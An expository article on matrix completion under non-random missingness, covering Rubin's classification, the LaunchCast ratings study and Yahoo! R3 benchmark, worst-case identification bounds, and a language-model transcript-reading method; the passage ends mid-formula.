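# Recovering a matrix when which entries are observed depends on their values

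## Tables with gaps, and why it matters which entries are seen

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a large table from a small share of its entries. The usual example is a table of ratings, with one row for each user of a music or film service, one column for each song or film, and in each cell the rating that user would give that item. Most users rate very little of the catalog, so most cells are empty, and the service wants to estimate the missing ratings. The same problem comes up in image processing, in surveys whose respondents skip questions, and in economics, where the rows may be regions and the columns policies in particular years.

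The observation mask is a second table of the same shape as the first, with a 1 wherever the analyst has the rating and a 0 wherever there is a gap. Analysts usually know the whole mask, even though they know only some of the ratings. *Concepts in incomplete data*, a section of a textbook on missing data, mentions an exception in questionnaires that ask people to tick every disease that applies to them. A blank box can mean either that the person does not have the disease or that they skipped the question, and the analyst cannot tell which from the data.

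### Why a few entries can be enough

Filling the gaps takes an assumption about structure, since without one the ratings in hand carry no information about the others. Most of the literature assumes low rank: every row of the table is a combination of a few underlying patterns. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, write the assumption in a standard form,

Xᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

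Here uᵢ is a list of r numbers describing user i (how much this person likes loud music, say, or sad music), and vⱼ is a list of r numbers describing item j on the same scales. The dot means multiplying the lists position by position and adding the products, and εᵢⱼ is noise specific to that cell. With 10,000 listeners and 1,000 songs, the table has ten million cells. If r is 10, 110,000 numbers describe all of the cells apart from the noise, and a few hundred thousand ratings might be enough to estimate those numbers.

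Low rank alone does not guarantee that the missing entries can be recovered. *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) gives the example of a table that is zero everywhere except in one corner. The table has rank one, but nobody can recover it without seeing that corner. Theorists therefore also assume incoherence, which means that no single row or column holds too much of the table's structure.

A typical algorithm then looks for the low-rank table Q that best matches the ratings in hand. It minimizes

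average of (Xᵢⱼ − Qᵢⱼ)² over the seen cells + λ × (a penalty on the complexity of Q)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average runs over the seen cells, while the aim is a small error over all cells. On average the two agree if every cell has the same chance of turning up in the data. That chance is the cell's propensity. When propensities differ from cell to cell, the average over seen cells becomes a biased estimate of the one that matters, as Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues explain in *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021). Early theory mostly avoided the difficulty by assuming equal propensities. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, regard that setting as often unrealistic, though later theory builds on it, and they observe that masks which carry information about the ratings have had much less attention.

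### Rubin's classification

The vocabulary for this comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made the gaps. Write X for the complete table, R for the mask, θ for the parameters behind the ratings and ψ for the parameters behind the mask. The joint probability factors as

P(R, X | θ, ψ) = P(R | X, ψ) × P(X | θ)

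This model first draws a complete table X from P(X | θ), and a mechanism P(R | X, ψ) then determines which cells are observed. We split X into the seen ratings S and the hidden ratings H.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R | S, H, ψ) = P(R | ψ). The ratings have no bearing on the mask.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(R | S, H, ψ) = P(R | S, ψ). The mask may depend on data that the analyst has, but not on the hidden ratings.
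- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R | S, H, ψ) does not simplify. The mask depends on H even after the analyst has taken S into account.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, from the same textbook, illustrates the classes with a weighing scale. If the scale loses readings because its batteries run out, the readings are missing completely at random. If it fails more often on soft surfaces, they are missing at random, provided the surface was recorded. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not at random.

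"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because the mask can be far from random in the everyday sense. A radio service might use the ratings it already has to choose which song to ask about next, and get an answer every time. The mask would be very lopsided, but the unseen ratings would still be missing at random, because their values did not affect which entries were observed.

What makes this class useful is a short calculation, which Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, set out for rating data. The analyst has S and R, and their probability is

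P(S, R | θ, ψ) = ∫ P(S, H | θ) × P(R | S, H, ψ) dH

= P(R | S, ψ) × ∫ P(S, H | θ) dH

= P(R | S, ψ) × P(S | θ)

The first line integrates over all possible values of the hidden ratings. The second line uses the missing at random assumption, under which the mask's factor does not involve H and so comes out of the integral, leaving the probability of the seen ratings. Since θ now appears only in P(S | θ), the θ that best fits the seen ratings also best fits the seen ratings and the mask together, and the analyst can ignore the mask. Under missing not at random, the second line does not follow because the mask's factor must stay inside the integral, so maximizing P(S | θ) maximizes the wrong function.

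Rubin's result also requires θ and ψ to be distinct, meaning that knowing one puts no limits on the other. When both conditions hold, statisticians call the mechanism ignorable.

Some calculations give wrong answers even when data are missing at random. *Concepts in incomplete data* gives the example of a study of 15-year-olds' body weight. Suppose boys miss the weighing more often than girls, but within each sex the absences are unrelated to weight. The weights are then missing at random given sex, but a plain average of the recorded weights is still wrong because it includes too few boys. The analyst has to average within each sex and then combine the results. If instead the heavier children refuse to be weighed, the weights are missing not at random, and filling the gaps from the recorded weights will understate obesity. Those children might still agree to have their waists measured, and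 recording waist circumference would bring the data closer to missing at random.

The class of missingness depends on which variables the analyst has. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a chosen set of variables and shows that enlarging the set can do harm. In the paper's analysis of sexual identity change in a Stockholm health cohort, adding income pulled the estimated effects toward zero, which suggested leaving it out.

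### A thousand ratings

Take 1,000 true ratings, of which 500 are 1s and 500 are 5s. The true mean is 3. Users reveal a 1 with probability 0.02 and a 5 with probability 0.20, not far from the 0.014 and 0.225 that Marlin and colleagues estimated for the lowest and highest ratings at an online radio service. About 10 of the 1s and 100 of the 5s reach the analyst, and their mean is

(10 × 1 + 100 × 5) / 110 ≈ 4.64

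A larger table gives the same wrong mean. Of a million ratings in the same proportions, about 10,000 1s and 100,000 5s are observed, and their mean is again 4.64. The standard error falls from about 0.11 to about 0.0035, so the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong number. The 890 ratings missing from the small table, 490 1s and 400 5s, have a mean of about 2.80.

Researchers usually test a method by setting aside some of the observed ratings and scoring its predictions on those, but this does not catch the mistake. Suppose one method predicts 4.64 for every cell and another predicts 3. On ratings set aside from the 110 observed ratings, the root-mean-square error is about 1.15 for the first method and 2 for the second. Over the whole table, the errors are about 2.58 and 2, so the second method is more accurate. Marlin and colleagues warn that error on such a test set can be an arbitrarily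 poor guide to error on the complete data.

The same counts would be harmless if the service also knew every listener's age and age explained the gaps. Suppose all the 1s come from listeners under thirty, all the 5s come from older ones, and whether a listener rates depends only on age. Within each age group, the seen ratings are then a random sample. The analyst knows that each group has 500 cells, so they average the two group means and get 3. Without the ages, the analyst would need the two propensities to weight the ratings back to their true shares, and these cannot be estimated from the 110 ratings alone.

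### The entry's own value, or hidden traits

Self-masking, in which an entry's own value sets its propensity, is one source of propensities that no recorded variable explains. *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) gives the strict form, in which only an outcome's own value and the fully recorded covariates can affect whether it is missing. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) gives income surveys and sensitive health questions as common examples, and notes that graphical models with self-masking never identify the full distribution without further assumptions.

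Selection on latent factors is a milder condition. Hidden traits of the row and column drive the mask, but the noise in an individual cell does not. For example, vegetarians seldom review steakhouses, but for a given person and restaurant, a better-than-expected meal is no more likely to be reviewed than a disappointing one. Agarwal and colleagues formalized this in 2026 by requiring the noise to average zero given all the row factors, all the column factors and the whole mask. They call the assumption fundamentally untestable.

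The thousand ratings fit either explanation. Suppose first that 500 cells have an underlying value uᵢ · vⱼ of 1 and 500 have 5, with no noise, and that hidden tastes decide who rates what. The choice of cells is badly skewed, but each of the 110 observed ratings equals its cell's underlying value, so a low-rank method that can link the empty cells to the filled ones has accurate data to work from. Now suppose instead that every cell has an underlying value of 3, that the listener's mood on the day turns it into a 1 or a 5, and that listeners mostly rate when their mood is good. The counts are the same, but the observed ratings are now on average 1.64 higher than the underlying values of their cells, and combining ratings across rows and columns cannot remove this shared error.

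In real tables, the chance that an entry is missing may depend both on its own value and on the hidden group its row belongs to. *Model-based Clustering with Missing Not At Random Data* (2021) allows for both.

Latent factors also don't fit neatly into Rubin's scheme, because the classification depends on whether they are treated as random or fixed. If an analyst treats uᵢ and vⱼ as hidden random quantities, a mask that depends on them makes the ratings missing not at random. Chen and colleagues treat them as fixed parameters. If the noise is also independent of the mask, the hidden ratings then have no further influence on the mask, but distinctness fails because the same traits govern both what people rate and how they rate it. Ignoring the mask would discard information about taste, so their method fits the ratings and the mask jointly.

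### One term, several meanings

Researchers use "missing not at random" to mean different things. Agarwal and colleagues noted in 2021 that many papers on matrix completion apply it to data that Rubin would have called missing at random, and in 2026 they found that the two classes were still often conflated. Their own 2021 usage also differs from Rubin's. Their definition of missing at random requires nonzero propensities and independence between entries, and they classify a method as missing at random even though its propensities depend on the rating itself, which makes the data missing not at random under Rubin's definition.

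*Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019) estimates the propensities from the mask, assuming that they also form a table with simple structure. Agarwal and colleagues class this as a limited version of the problem, because each entry is still observed independently with positive probability. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) finds that two standard references seem to define "missing not at random" only as "not MAR".

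"Missing at random" has two meanings. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 condition concerns only the mask that occurred, while most later authors impose it on every mask that could have occurred. They describe a dispute over a variable that happened to have no gaps, although its value affected the chance of a gap. Heitjan called the data missing at random and Diggle disagreed, and each was correct by his own definition. Mathur and colleagues adopt the stronger condition because properties such as consistency, which concern repeated samples, require it. A method's label is therefore less informative than what the method allows the mask to depend on and whether it needs every cell to have some chance of being observed.

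### Two separate harms

The first harm is that the observed entries are unrepresentative. In the thousand ratings, the analyst sees both kinds of entry, but in the wrong proportions. Only ten of the 110 observed ratings are 1s, while a fair sample of that size would have about 55.

If the propensity of a 1 drops from 0.02 to zero, the analyst sees about 100 ratings of 5 and nothing else. The data would be exactly the same if the 500 ratings of 1 had been 2s or 3s, and no weighting can restore a kind of entry that is absent. The assumption of positivity rules out this second harm, that some kinds of entry are never seen, by requiring every entry to have a propensity above zero. The usual error guarantees depend heavily on this assumption. As Agarwal and colleagues summarize them, the bounds on average squared error grow with the rank, shrink as the table gets larger, and have a power of the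 smallest propensity in the denominator. As that propensity approaches zero, the bounds grow without limit and no longer guarantee anything about the error.

Policy data violate positivity by construction. If a region adopts one program in a given year, we cannot observe its outcome under a competing program that year. Entries are also not observed independently, because observing one of these two outcomes rules out observing the other.

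Agarwal and colleagues simulated both harms in 2021 by hiding entries of the same table of ratings in three ways. They ran softImpute, a standard low-rank algorithm, with a correction for unequal propensities. When every entry had the same chance of appearing, the algorithm recovered the distribution of the true ratings very well. When the chances varied in a way that skewed the observed ratings but all stayed above zero, the recovered distribution was noticeably biased despite the correction. The bias was much worse in the third case, where some entries had no chance of appearing and whether one entry appeared affected whether others did. Because this case violates both positivity and independence, the simulation does not show how much of the bias came from the entries that had no chance of appearing.

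## The LaunchCast radio study: people rate the songs they love

In a simulation, researchers can check their estimates against the complete table of ratings, but nobody has that table for a real music service. In 2005, in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, Marlin, Roweis and Zemel proposed a survey to get around this. People would first rate whichever items they chose, and researchers would train their models on those ratings. The same people would then rate items that the researchers picked at random. Because the second set is a random sample, the error on it is an unbiased estimate of the error over the whole table. Marlin and his colleagues expected the survey to be difficult with films but simple with music, because people can listen to a clip of a song they don't know.

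Researchers from Yahoo! and the University of Toronto ran such a survey the next year on LaunchCast, an internet radio service whose listeners shaped their own stations by rating songs from 1 to 5. Between August 22 and September 12, 2006, listeners in the US could join by clicking a link in the player, and 35,786 people contributed data. Marlin and colleagues based most of their analysis on the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the study's songs. Participants answered sixteen multiple-choice questions and then rated ten random songs from a fixed list of 1,000, with the artist, title and a thirty-second clip for each. The researchers also retrieved each participant's earlier ratings of those 1,000 songs from the LaunchCast database. This gave them both a random and a self-selected sample of ratings from the same people, drawn from the same list of songs.

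The sample is random only within this table. The 1,000 songs all had at least 500 existing ratings, so obscure music is absent, and the listeners were volunteers who already rated songs fairly often.

### How listeners described their own habits

One group of questions asked how often people rate a song when they hear it, depending on how much they like it.

| How often they rate it | Hate it | Don't like it | Neutral | Like it | Love it |
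|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 77.56% | 64.20% | 36.50% | 72.57% | 93.91% |
| Often | 12.46% | 22.50% | 26.83% | 25.30% | 5.46% |
| Infrequently | 1.63% | 4.44% | 24.87% | 1.48% | 0.20% |
| Very infrequently | 1.59% | 4.17% | 9.46% | 0.54% | 0.35% |
| Never | 6.76% | 4.69% | 2.33% | 0.11% | 0.07% |

93.91% of respondents said they "very often" rate songs they love, compared with 36.50% for songs they feel neutral about. When asked directly, 64.85% said their preferences affect whether they rate a song.

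Listeners also report rating the songs they hate. In 2011 Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems*, called this pattern an apathy effect and attributed it to the design of the service. Listeners could control what the station played only by rating songs, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and no need to rate songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues expect the pattern to differ on services with other controls and incentives.

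The researchers estimate the probability that a rating is recorded at 0.014 for a 1 and 0.225 for a 5, so a 5 is about sixteen times as likely to be in the database. The survey alone would suggest a much smaller gap, because people said they rate the songs they hate nearly as often as the songs they love. The discrepancy probably arises because the survey question begins "If I hear a song", while a rating gets into the database only if the station plays the song and the listener then rates it. Most of the difference is presumably due to stations seldom playing songs that their listeners hate.

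### Random ratings against self-selected ones

The random ratings contained many times fewer 4s and 5s than the self-selected ratings of the same 5,400 people. To compare the two sets song by song, Marlin and colleagues used the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D = Σᵥ [ Sᵥ log(Sᵥ / Bᵥ) + Bᵥ log(Bᵥ / Sᵥ) ]

Here Sᵥ is the share of a song's random ratings that equal v, and Bᵥ is the same share among its self-selected ratings. D is zero when the two distributions match. The median D over the 1,000 songs was 0.875 bits. For comparison, D would be about 0.88 bits for a yes-or-no question whose "yes" share went from 31% to 69%. Each song has only about 54 random ratings, so chance alone would produce some divergence, about 0.15 bits by a rough calculation.

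In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both in the survey and while listening to the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people rate more harshly in a survey.

Even so, Marlin and colleagues caution that the difference between the distributions does not prove that the ratings are missing not at random. If a station chose songs using only recorded ratings, and the listener rated everything it played, the ratings would show the same kind of skew but the gaps would be missing at random. Comparing the distributions song by song cannot distinguish this from self-masking. The survey answers are therefore important, because listeners report directly that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. The researchers consider the two kinds of evidence compelling together. However, the survey answers are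 self-reports, and they do not show how much of the skew comes from listeners' decisions and how much from the station's choice of songs.

### A joint model of tastes and gaps

If the mask depends on the hidden ratings, the analyst has to model both. Marlin and colleagues combined a simple model of tastes with an even simpler model of the mask. The combined model generates each listener's row of the table in three steps.

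1. The listener belongs to one of K taste groups, and to group z with probability θ_z.
2. The listener has a rating for every song, which follows the group's tastes. A member of group z gives song m the rating v with probability β_vmz.
3. Each rating is seen or hidden according to a biased coin, with one coin for each of the five rating values. A rating of v is seen with probability μᵥ.

The first two steps are a mixture model whose table of expected ratings has rank at most K, since every row is one of K patterns. The third step is pure self-masking, with the same five observation probabilities for every listener and song.

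Under this model, the probability of one listener's seen ratings and gaps is

Σ_z θ_z × Π_m γ_mz

where γ_mz = μᵥ β_vmz if the listener's rating of song m is on record as v, and γ_mz = Σᵥ (1 − μᵥ) β_vmz if there is a gap.

Gaps carry information in the joint model, but not in a model that ignores the mask, which would use β_vmz for a seen rating and 1 for a gap. Suppose everyone in one group would give a certain song a 5 and everyone in another would give it a 1. With the probabilities above, the probability of a gap is 0.775 in the first group and 0.986 in the second. One gap therefore multiplies the odds that a listener belongs to the second group by about 1.27, and ten such gaps multiply them by about 11.

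The groups and the hidden ratings are both unknown, so the researchers fitted the model by expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current values of θ, β and μ to compute how likely each listener is to belong to each group and, for each gap, how likely the hidden rating is to be each value from 1 to 5. Within group z, the probability that the hidden rating is v is (1 − μᵥ) β_vmz divided by the sum of that expression over all five values.

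The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the parameters from them. Each θ_z becomes the average probability of membership in group z, and each β_vmz becomes the share of v among the group's ratings of song m, both seen and hidden. The observation probabilities become

μᵥ = seen ratings of v / (seen ratings of v + expected hidden ratings of v)

apart from small counts that the priors add. The two steps repeat until the fit hardly changes. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

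### The result with known observation probabilities

Marlin and colleagues set aside 400 of the 5,400 participants to estimate μ separately, so that they could find out how well the model could do in the best case. These participants' ratings of randomly chosen songs gave the share of each rating value v in the full table, and their earlier ratings gave the probability that a cell is both seen and equal to v. Dividing the second by the first gives μᵥ. For ratings from 1 to 5, the estimates were 0.014, 0.011, 0.027, 0.063 and 0.225.

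They then fixed μ at these values and fitted the taste groups to about 218,000 self-selected ratings from 10,000 listeners, half of them survey participants. They tested the model on the 50,000 random ratings from the 5,000 participants. The joint model's lowest mean absolute error was 0.7148 rating points, with ten groups. This was 41% lower than the best error of the same mixture model without a model of the mask, which was 1.2126, with one group. Adding groups made the plain mixture slightly worse on the random ratings because it then matched the self-selected ratings more closely.

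The joint model had an advantage in this comparison because it used information from 4,000 random ratings that the plain mixture lacked. Some of the gain may come from simply having a random sample, and the experiment did not include a simpler method with the same information. Still, the result is useful for anyone running such a service, because five numbers estimated from 400 people greatly improved predictions for 5,000 others.

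### Almost every missing rating becomes a 2

A service without random ratings would have to learn μ from the self-selected data. Marlin and colleagues tried this, and helped the procedure by centering its prior on the values they had just estimated. They varied the prior's strength, which is roughly the number of imaginary cells supporting each of the five values, from 200 to 100,000. The errors were clearly lower than the plain mixture's but still far from 0.7148, because the fit had converged to a solution in which almost every missing rating was a 2.

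The formula for a gap suggests how this can happen. If nearly all hidden ratings are 2s, the estimate of μ₂ falls close to zero, and the other four probabilities rise toward 1 because few hidden ratings have other values. The chance of a gap for song m in group z is then roughly β_2mz, so this parameter mainly describes how often the group leaves the song unrated rather than how often it would give the song a 2. This can greatly improve the fit when some songs attract far more ratings than others, because five observation probabilities that apply to every song cannot otherwise reproduce differences in popularity.

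Marlin and colleagues had found similar solutions in 2005, with synthetic data and with film ratings from EachMovie. For the synthetic data, they suspected the cause was large differences in how often people rate each item. The size of the table also helps explain why the prior did not prevent the collapse. Even at their strongest, the five priors amount to about 500,000 imaginary cells, while the table has ten million real ones.

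Predicting 2 almost everywhere still beats the plain mixture because most ratings of the randomly chosen songs are low. A prediction of 2 is rarely far off, whereas a model fitted to ratings of songs that users chose themselves predicts ratings that are too high.

Marlin (2008), in *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*, tried two ways out. One was to average over many plausible fits in place of the single best one, without fixing the number of groups in advance. This version seemed prone to the same collapse, so the search for a single best fit was probably not the cause. The other was to give each song d its own popularity term ω_d:

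P(seen | rating v, song d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σᵥ + ω_d)))

Here σᵥ is the effect of the rating's value. This model did better than the one with five shared probabilities, as expected if popularity had been distorting the fit, but still worse than the model that took μ from random ratings. Marlin also proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the data determine μ if the model with five probabilities is exactly right. No real service is likely to meet that condition, and without it the ratings and the mask alone do not determine μ.

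### Why held-out self-selected ratings hide the problem

Marlin tested the models on random ratings and also, as is usual, on held-out self-selected ratings. The errors below are mean absolute errors for new listeners, divided by 1.6, the average error when guesses and true ratings are both spread evenly over the five values. On this scale, the two errors from 2007 are about 0.45 and 0.76.

| Model | Error on random ratings | Error on held-out self-selected ratings |
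|---|---|---|
| Mixture, mask ignored | 0.7725 | 0.5779 |
| Mixture with five observation probabilities, learned | 0.5431 | 0.6661 |
| Mixture with a popularity term per song, learned | 0.5038 | 0.7029 |
| Mixture with five observation probabilities from random ratings | 0.4456 | 0.7088 |

The four models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two tests. A team with only the usual test would have chosen the plain mixture, the worst of the four at predicting ratings across the whole table.

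The held-out ratings went through the same selection as the training ratings, so a model that has learned the effects of that selection tends to score well on them. This is why, with the thousand ratings, always guessing 4.64 beat always guessing 3 on the held-out ratings, although it was worse over the whole table.

Marlin's experiment with Jester, a system that recommends jokes, shows the same effect appearing gradually. He took 15,000 users who had rated the same ten jokes and hid some of their ratings, keeping a rating of v with probability 0.5 + s(v − 3). At s = 0, every rating is equally likely to be kept or hidden, while at s = 0.25, every 5 is kept and every 1 is hidden. As s increased, the plain mixture's error on random jokes rose, but its error on self-selected jokes fell because the remaining ratings were increasingly concentrated at the high end and so were easier to guess.

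Marlin also trained a model on self-selected ratings and some random ones, and it did well on both tests. The model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of small neural network, with separate terms for songs that a listener had and had not chosen to rate. Its errors were 0.4553 on random ratings and 0.5506 on self-selected ones.

### Ranking songs

A radio service mostly needs to know which songs to play next, so the order of the predictions matters more than their exact values. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, published the first empirical study of how this kind of missingness affects ranking. They sorted each listener's test songs by predicted rating and scored the first L of them by

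Σ (2^x − 1) / log(1 + l)

where x is the listener's true rating of the song in position l. Dividing by the same sum for the best possible order gives the normalized discounted cumulative gain, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Before the discount for position, a 5 contributes 31 points, a 4 contributes 15 and a 1 contributes one.

Marlin and Zemel compared the plain mixture and two joint models with matrix factorization, a standard low-rank method, and with a nearest-neighbor method. The plain mixture ranked lists of ten self-selected songs as well as the joint models did. On lists of ten random songs, both joint models ranked significantly better than the plain mixture and matrix factorization. The difference had again not shown up in the usual test, on self-selected songs, which Marlin and Zemel attribute to matching biases in the training and test data that cancel out.

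The improvement in ranking was much smaller than the improvement in predicted ratings. In Marlin's thesis, the plain mixture scored 0.8162 on random songs and the joint model with popularity terms scored 0.8398. One likely reason is that overestimating every rating by the same amount doesn't change the order of the songs. The authors acknowledged in 2011 that the test also has a weakness. Most of the ten random songs have low ratings, so the score may largely reflect how well a model sorts songs that the listener doesn't much like. They still preferred it to a test on self-selected songs, and left open how to build a better one.

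### The data as a benchmark

Yahoo! made a version of the data available to researchers, who now usually call it Yahoo! R3. It covers 15,400 listeners and 1,000 songs, with about 250,000 ratings of songs that listeners chose to rate and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs from the 5,400 survey participants. The ratings of randomly chosen songs cover 1% of the possible pairs of participant and song. If a listener had rated a song both by choice and in the survey, the release dropped the rating made by choice. Marlin thinks the release should have kept both ratings, but that dropping one has only a small effect.

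Many later papers use the dataset to compare ways of handling the mask. *not-MIWAE* (2020) compares models that ignore the mask, propensity-weighted models and joint models, training them on the self-selected ratings and testing them on the random ones. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) uses both sets of ratings to study how the missing-data mechanism affects matrix completion. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014) replaces the taste groups and the five coins in Marlin and Zemel's mixture with two matrix factorizations, one for the ratings and one for the mask, and reports better results.

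Papers that use R3 do not all follow the same protocol. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) sets aside 10% of the self-selected ratings for validation. *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) uses 5% of the random ratings for validation and another 5% to train methods that can use them, then tests on the remaining 90%. Each 5% is about 2,700 ratings, not far below the 4,000 that made such a difference in 2007, so scores from the two protocols are not directly comparable.

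Few datasets offer a random test sample of this kind, and the early ones are small. *KuaiRand* (2022) lists several, including Coat, in which 290 people each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones from a catalog of 300. *KuaiRand* describes both Coat and R3 as too small to represent real services, and offers a larger dataset from the video app Kuaishou, which showed some users random videos.

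## Customer ratings never left: what the observed data cannot settle

Most services have nothing like LaunchCast's random ratings. An online shop that asks customers to rate a support chat knows how many did not respond, but not what ratings they would have given. To correct for the missing ratings, the shop would need to know how the chance of responding depends on the rating. It cannot learn this from its own records without a further assumption, however much data it collects.

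### Different populations, identical data

Suppose the thousand ratings from earlier belong to a thousand customers of such a shop. Ten customers left a 1, 100 left a 5 and 890 left nothing. Half of the thousand would actually have given a 1. But the shop could have received the same data if 90% would have given a 1, provided that very few of those customers left a rating and everyone who would have given a 5 did. The table shows four populations that fit these data.

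| Population | Would give a 1 | Would give a 5 | Chance that a 1 responds | Chance that a 5 responds | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| 90% 1s | 900 | 100 | 0.011 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Silent customers resemble the others | 91 | 909 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.64 |
| All silent customers are 5s | 10 | 990 | 1 | 0.10 | 4.96 |

In every row, a randomly chosen customer leaves a 1 with probability 0.01, leaves a 5 with probability 0.10 and leaves no rating with probability 0.89. The likelihood of the data depends only on these three probabilities, so all four populations fit equally well. Even with a million customers, the shop would know the three probabilities very precisely but could not tell which row was correct, so the chance of responding given the rating is not identified. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, shows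 formally that when the analyst sees outcomes selectively, the data do not determine their mean without additional assumptions.

In the third row, the gaps are missing at random. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that such a row always exists. Any model of values and gaps has two parts. One gives the probabilities of everything the analyst sees, including the mask, and the other gives the distribution of the hidden values given that information. The analyst can check only the first part against the data. The counterpart keeps the first part and replaces the second with the distribution that missing at random implies, so its fit is identical. The third row is the counterpart of every other row in the table.

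So a statistical test cannot settle whether data are missing at random. Tests for this compare models within a family the analyst has chosen, and their results depend on assuming that family is correct.

Fithian and Mazumder (2017), in *Flexible Low-Rank Statistical Modeling with Side Information*, draw the same conclusion for matrix completion, where assuming low rank does not remove the problem. They suggest using other records. Netflix, for example, might know which films a user watched on its recommendation, which the user searched for, and which the user rated without watching on Netflix. It could train a model on ratings from the last two groups and test it on the first. If the model predicted poorly, Netflix would have evidence that how a user came to rate a film matters, and could add that information to the model.

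A specific enough model can still produce a unique answer, but that answer depends on details that nobody can check. The LaunchCast model had this problem. Its observation probabilities were identified in theory, but in practice it drifted toward making almost every hidden rating a 2.

### Worst-case bounds on a mean

Even without any assumption about who responds, the data rule out some answers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reviews an approach that the same economist proposed in 1989. By the law of total probability,

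mean = P(seen) × (mean of the seen) + P(missing) × (mean of the missing)

The shop can estimate everything on the right except the last term, and on a scale from 1 to 5 that term must lie between 1 and 5. Suppose 20% of customers respond and their mean rating is 4.5. The lowest possible mean for all customers is

0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7

and the highest is

0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.9

These bounds are sharp, which means that every value between them is the mean of some population that fits the data. The interval's width is the length of the scale times the share missing, here 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. For the thousand ratings, the bounds are 1.4 and 4.96, the lowest and highest means in the table.

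A larger sample contains the same proportion of missing ratings, so it gives more precise estimates of the interval's two ends but does not narrow the interval. Manski therefore distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate, from an identification problem, which remains even in an infinite sample.

The same reasoning gives bounds on a proportion. Among customers who left no rating, the share who would give a 2 or less could be anything from 0 to 1, so the width of the interval for that share among all customers equals the fraction who left no rating. A proportion can be bounded this way even for a quantity with no maximum, such as income, whose mean would have no upper bound. Researchers who study bail use similar bounds, because courts learn how a defendant behaves on release only if they release that defendant.

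In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a related worst-case calculation for surveys, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that researchers who find the interval too wide should admit how little they know. He thinks that data from passive observation are rarely missing at random, and that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

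Cochran's complaint is hard to dismiss for a large table of ratings. About 98% of the entries in Yahoo! R3's self-selected ratings are missing, so the worst-case interval for the average rating covers about 98% of the scale. The bounds on a single missing entry are 1 and 5, which give no basis for recommending a song. The bounds are still useful for judging other methods, because any narrower answer depends on an assumption for its extra precision.

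### The Slovenian plebiscite

A 1990 survey offers a rare chance to compare bounds and models with the truth. A month before Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia, their government asked a sample of them whether they favored independence and whether they would attend the plebiscite. Many answered "don't know" to one or both questions. The government would count staying home as a no, so the quantity to estimate was the share of people who both favored independence and would attend.

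Molenberghs and colleagues report that counting every unresolved case as a no gives a lower bound of 0.694, and counting every one as a yes gives an upper bound of 0.904. The plebiscite result was 0.885. Dropping everyone with an incomplete answer gives 0.928, which is above the upper bound. That method discards people who said no to one question and "don't know" to the other, although they count as a no whatever the missing answer would have been.

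Molenberghs and colleagues also fitted nine models with different assumptions about the "don't know" answers, and the estimates ranged from 0.741 to 0.892. Four of the models reproduced the observed counts perfectly but divided the missing answers very differently. These four all had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gave 0.892. An earlier team's model, which treated the missing answers as non-ignorable, had given 0.782.

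The researchers take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. One plebiscite is weak evidence for a general rule, and the LaunchCast study suggests the opposite, since the models that ignored the mask did worst on randomly selected songs. In both cases, the analysts learned which assumption worked better only because they later obtained data from outside the original sample.

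### Adding a reading of every transcript

A shop may have a transcript of every customer's chat, even when the customer leaves no rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses these transcripts to narrow the worst-case bounds. A language model reads every transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether the chat resolved the customer's problem. Call the answer the reading, F. As before, Y is the customer's true rating, and R is 1 if the customer leaves a rating and 0 otherwise.

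The method assumes that F is independent of R given Y. Among customers who would all give a 5, those whose chats got a good reading must be just as likely to respond as those whose chats got a bad one. The reading can be related to responding overall, as long as the rating explains the whole relationship. It can also be inaccurate. Both a perfect reading and random noise satisfy the assumption, although noise would not narrow the bounds.

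Chen and colleagues turn the assumption into a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. It uses three quantities:

- α(f, y) is the share of all customers who respond, have reading f and give rating y. The shop can estimate it.
- β(f) is the share of all customers who stay silent and have reading f. The shop can estimate this too.
- w(y) is the number of silent customers with true rating y for each one who responds. If a customer with rating y responds with probability π(y), then w(y) = 1/π(y) − 1. This is the unknown.

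Adding α(f, y) over the readings gives α(y), the share of all customers who respond with rating y. The program is then

minimize, and then maximize: Σ_y y × α(y) × (1 + w(y))

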